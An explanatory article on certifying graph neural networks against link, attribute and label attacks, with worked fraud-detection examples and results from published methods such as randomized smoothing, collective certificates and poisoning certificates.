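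When the total number of changes is limited, each change at one node leaves fewer for the others. This makes the problem NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it exactly. Bojchevski and Günnemann instead compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, it still proves that the node is safe.

Reducing α increased the share of certified nodes and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. A smaller α keeps the walk closer to its starting point, which limits the effect of altered links but also the evidence a defender can get from genuine ones. In the example of the three accounts, A3's average is negative once α falls below 0.4, and the defender can no longer detect it from its links.

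The tests also protected enough links to keep the whole graph connected, so the adversary could never isolate an account. A fraudster could isolate their own by dropping every accomplice.

### Random copies and a majority vote

Neither of these certificates covers an adversary who changes attributes and links together. Randomized smoothing does, and it works with any GNN. The defender makes many randomly altered copies of the graph, uses the network to classify the target in each copy and takes a majority vote. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes the result as a new "smoothed" classifier, and the guarantee applies to this classifier, not to the original network.

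The usual approach flips every entry in the data with the same probability, which would add too many links to a sparse graph. On Cora-ML, a 1% chance of adding each missing link would give every paper about 28 random links, while the average paper has about six real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) therefore uses one probability for removing existing links or attributes and a much smaller one for adding new ones.

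Suppose the defender classifies many random copies of the graph and takes a majority vote, making each copy by removing each link with probability 0.8 and never adding any. An account has many malicious neighbours, and the classifier labels it bad in 99% of the copies. The adversary now adds a link from this account to an honest one. In 80% of the new copies, the random deletions remove that link, and these copies are indistinguishable from copies of the original graph. At least 0.8 × 99% = 79% of the votes are therefore still for "bad". After three added links the guaranteed share is 0.8³ × 99% = 51%, so the account is certified against three additions. After four it is 41%, which is no longer a majority.

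If the adversary instead cuts r links, the altered graph's copies look like the copies of the original in which all r links happened to disappear, which make up 0.8ʳ of the original copies. In the worst case, all of the 1% of votes for "good" came from those copies, so "good" can receive at most 1% / 0.8ʳ of the new votes. That stays below half for up to 17 cuts. The account is therefore certified against 17 cuts but only three additions, and even a unanimous vote wouldn't certify it against a fourth addition.

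The pattern was the same in experiments on attribute changes. The table shows the largest number of changes that Bojchevski and colleagues could certify for a GCN, averaged over all nodes.

| Chance of adding an absent attribute | Chance of removing a present one | Removals certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 60% | 10.0 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.7 | 4.9 |
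| 0% | 80% | 18.7 | 2.1 |

Bojchevski and colleagues covered both kinds of change by randomly altering attributes and links together, with separate probabilities for each. On Cora-ML, the joint certificates were slightly weaker than those for one kind of change alone. Changes to links were harder to certify against than changes to attributes, and added links were the hardest. They concluded that none of the three GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changed links.

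The random deletions also destroy evidence. A3 has only two links, and at a deletion rate of 80% it loses both in 64% of the copies. If the joint method classified each copy, it would label A3 good in most of them, so the majority vote would miss the account that the links had exposed. Training the network on randomly altered data reduces this kind of loss. In one set of tests on Cora-ML attributes, accuracy varied by at most two points across the noise levels.

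The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because it relies on a sample of copies. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies per certificate on the graphs and set this chance at 1%. Certifying every test node on Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes.

Certificates against cuts are useful even when the adversary mainly adds links, because the recorded graph may already contain camouflage links and the defender wants to know whether an account's label would change without them. If an account is labeled benign and certified against ten cuts, removing any ten of its links would not change that label. A platform could send accounts that are labeled benign but lack such a certificate for review.

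### One budget for all the targets

Certificates for single nodes overstate what an adversary can do to many nodes at once. Suppose there are two separate copies of the three-account group, A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the adversary may make two changes in total. Hiding A3 takes two changes, and so does hiding B3, so neither gets a certificate. A defender who counts certificates has to assume that both could escape. But hiding both would take four changes, so at least one is still detected.

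*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023) turns this argument into a general method. The adversary has to fool all its targets with a single altered graph, so every change it makes near one target leaves less of the budget for the others.

The method starts from certificates for single nodes. For each node n, let pₙ be the smallest number of changes for which the single-node certificate fails. For attribute changes, the adversary's problem is then to maximise

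Σ tₙ

subject to

- Σ bₘ ≥ pₙtₙ for every node n, where the sum covers the nodes m that can influence n
- Σ bₘ ≤ r over the whole graph
- tₙ = 0 or 1

Here bₘ is the number of changes at node m, r is the total budget, and tₙ is 1 if node n might be lost. In the example, r is 2 and pₙ is 2 for both A3 and B3. The other four accounts are safe at this budget, because hiding A1 or A2 takes at least four changes. The adversary can make both changes in either group, or one in each, and the sum never exceeds 1. The collective certificate therefore covers five of the six accounts, compared with four when the defender certifies each node separately.

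For large graphs, Schuchardt and colleagues allow fractional values, which makes the problem a linear program. As with the other relaxations, this can only overstate the damage. If the solution is 1.5 lost accounts, the true number is at most one.

They tested the method on citation networks and on networks of news articles and web pages. The table shows the gains on CiteSeer, which in their version has 2,110 nodes and 3,668 links. Each figure is an average certified budget for the whole graph, with each budget weighted by the share of nodes still certified at that budget.

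| Change | Single-node method | Certified separately | Certified together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes removed | Randomized smoothing | 7.18 | 351.73 |
| Attributes added, at most 21 per node | Linear program | 17.12 | 971.36 |

These gains are large, but the GCN itself is no more robust than before. The earlier count assumed that an adversary with a budget of 350 changes could make all 350 at every node at once. Even 971 additions are enough to use the full allowance at only 46 nodes.

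The method also handles attribute and link changes together. When attributes were removed and links cut on Cora-ML, the collective certificate could keep at least half the nodes certified against up to 39 attribute removals, compared with six for separate certificates. With 1,000 cut links in total, limiting the attacker to one cut per node more than doubled the share of certified nodes. The calculations took from under a second to several minutes.

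A collective certificate gives the number of safe nodes but doesn't identify them. In the example, the defender knows that A3 or B3 will stay caught, but not which one. The certificate is useful against someone who runs thousands of fake accounts and needs most of them to survive. It offers no extra protection against a fraudster who needs only one account and can use the whole attack budget on it.

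The main gap is that the method doesn't cover added links, because it relies on changes in one part of the graph being unable to affect distant nodes, and a new link can bring any two nodes close together. Schuchardt and colleagues describe additions as less relevant in practice. This is doubtful for fraud, where buying or requesting links to honest users is a common tactic. Bojchevski and colleagues themselves note that in many applications an adversary can add links more easily than remove them.

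*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) provides a collective certificate against attacks that add new nodes and their links. The exact problem is NP-hard, so the method uses a linear program instead. It certified more nodes, and against larger attacks, than earlier methods.

### When the adversary acts before training

The certificates so far cover evasion but not poisoning. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) cites a case in which one wrong label cut a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small version of Cora-ML.

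That paper gives exact certificates against changed labels, and *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) gives certificates against changed attributes. Both rely on a mathematical description of how extremely wide networks learn, so the proofs don't strictly apply to networks of ordinary width. The label method handles only about 100 to 200 training labels.

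A more practical approach is to divide the training data among many networks. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) assign every link and every known label to one of k groups, train a separate GNN on each group and combine their predictions by vote. Adding or deleting one link, or changing one label, affects only one group and therefore at most one vote.

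Suppose 160 of 250 networks label an account malicious and 90 label it benign. Each change can move at most one vote from malicious to benign. After 35 changes the vote is at worst 125 to 125, and if ties count as malicious, the account is still labeled malicious. It is therefore certified against any 35 changes to links, labels or both. With k networks, no account can be certified against more than k/2 changes, so the defender wants many networks.

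Dividing the data into groups works well for images, where datasets are large. With 1,000 groups, half the CIFAR-10 test images are classified correctly and certified to remain so under 392 changed labels. Graphs have far fewer labels and links to divide. On Cora-ML, splitting the labels into 80 groups cut accuracy from about 79% to about 40%, and splitting the links into more than 50 groups left almost no connections within each group. A certificate against changed links is worth having only if the certified accuracy exceeds that of a detector that ignores links.

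According to Gosch and colleagues, the link certificates in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) fail this standard. The method is designed to guarantee protection against arbitrary changes to the nodes, attributes and links of the training data, but its certified accuracy against link changes was lower than that of a network that ignored links.

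Gosch and colleagues address the shortage by generating more training data within each group. Their method first spreads the group's few known labels along links, then trains a GNN and uses its most confident predictions as additional labels. It also adds links between nodes that seem to belong to the same class. Each group uses only its own share of the labels and links, so a change in one group still cannot affect another.

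This brought accuracy without an attack back to about 80% for the label certificate, 76% for the link certificate and 67% for both together. The tests used up to 800 groups for changed links, which limits the certificate to 400 changes, or about 5% of the links in Cora-ML. The certified share falls well before that limit, since reaching it requires a unanimous vote. The label certificate worked on arXiv, with about 170,000 papers, but creating new links was too computationally demanding there. The largest network in the main tests of the link certificate was PubMed, with 19,717 papers.

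The method assumes homophily, because it links nodes that seem to share a class. It also assumes that attributes are clean, because it uses them to assign each link to a group. An adversary who edits an account's profile could move all of that account's links to other groups and affect many votes at once. The certificate therefore covers combined changes to links and labels, but not combined changes to links and profiles.

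### When should the label change?

A certificate counts every change of label as a failure, even when the new label is correct. If a biology paper loses its citations to biology and gains twenty to physics, "physics" may be the better label. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues call a classifier over-robust if it keeps a prediction after the evidence for that prediction is gone.

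They measure this on their synthetic graphs, where they know each node's most likely class. An attack has fooled the classifier if it changes the predicted label but not the most likely class. The classifier is over-robust if an attack changes the most likely class but not the predicted label.

The table shows how often a node's most likely class changed after links were added from it to nodes of the other class. An ideal classifier that used only attributes would be right 68% of the time with weak attributes and 93% with strong ones.

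| Links added | Weak attributes | Strong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2% |
| 2 | 26% | 6% |
| 3 | 47% | 14% |
| 4 | 67% | 26% |
| The node's number of links plus 2 | 99% | 52% |

With weak attributes, a classifier certified against three added links would therefore miss the most likely class for almost half of these altered nodes. Every GNN tested was over-robust, meaning that it sometimes kept its prediction after the most likely class had changed. In one setting where attributes gave little information, over-robustness made up about 30% of a GCN's measured robustness. On Cora-ML, where nobody can calculate the most likely class, the typical paper with a single link kept its predicted label even after gaining more than ten links to another class.

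Gosch and colleagues also prove that robustness need not reduce accuracy on a newly added node, if a robust classifier is defined as one that changes the node's label exactly when its most likely class changes. An ideal classifier is then both robust and accurate.

In fraud detection, a user's label should not always change with their links, because a fraudster who makes honest friends is still a fraudster. If A3 cuts its links to A1 and A2 and makes several honest friends, it may be a fraudster hiding from the detector or an honest user who has dropped two bad contacts. A certificate that keeps A3 labelled "bad" would stop the fraudster from evading detection, but it would also keep the honest user wrongly labelled.

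Robust "benign" labels have a similar drawback. If a criminal takes over an honest account and starts linking it to accomplices, the detector should change the label quickly, but a certificate against ten added links guarantees that the first ten won't change it. However, a label that changes too easily would let fraudsters frame an honest user by befriending them. The right budget may therefore differ between the two labels, and between new accounts and old ones.

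Gosch and colleagues suggest adding label propagation to a GCN as a partial remedy for stolen accounts. A GCN normally uses the attributes of a node's neighbours but not their known labels. Label propagation spreads those labels along links, so a new link to a known fraudster directly affects the node's classification. In the setting where 30% of the GCN's robustness was excessive, adding label propagation reduced that share to 21% without lowering accuracy.
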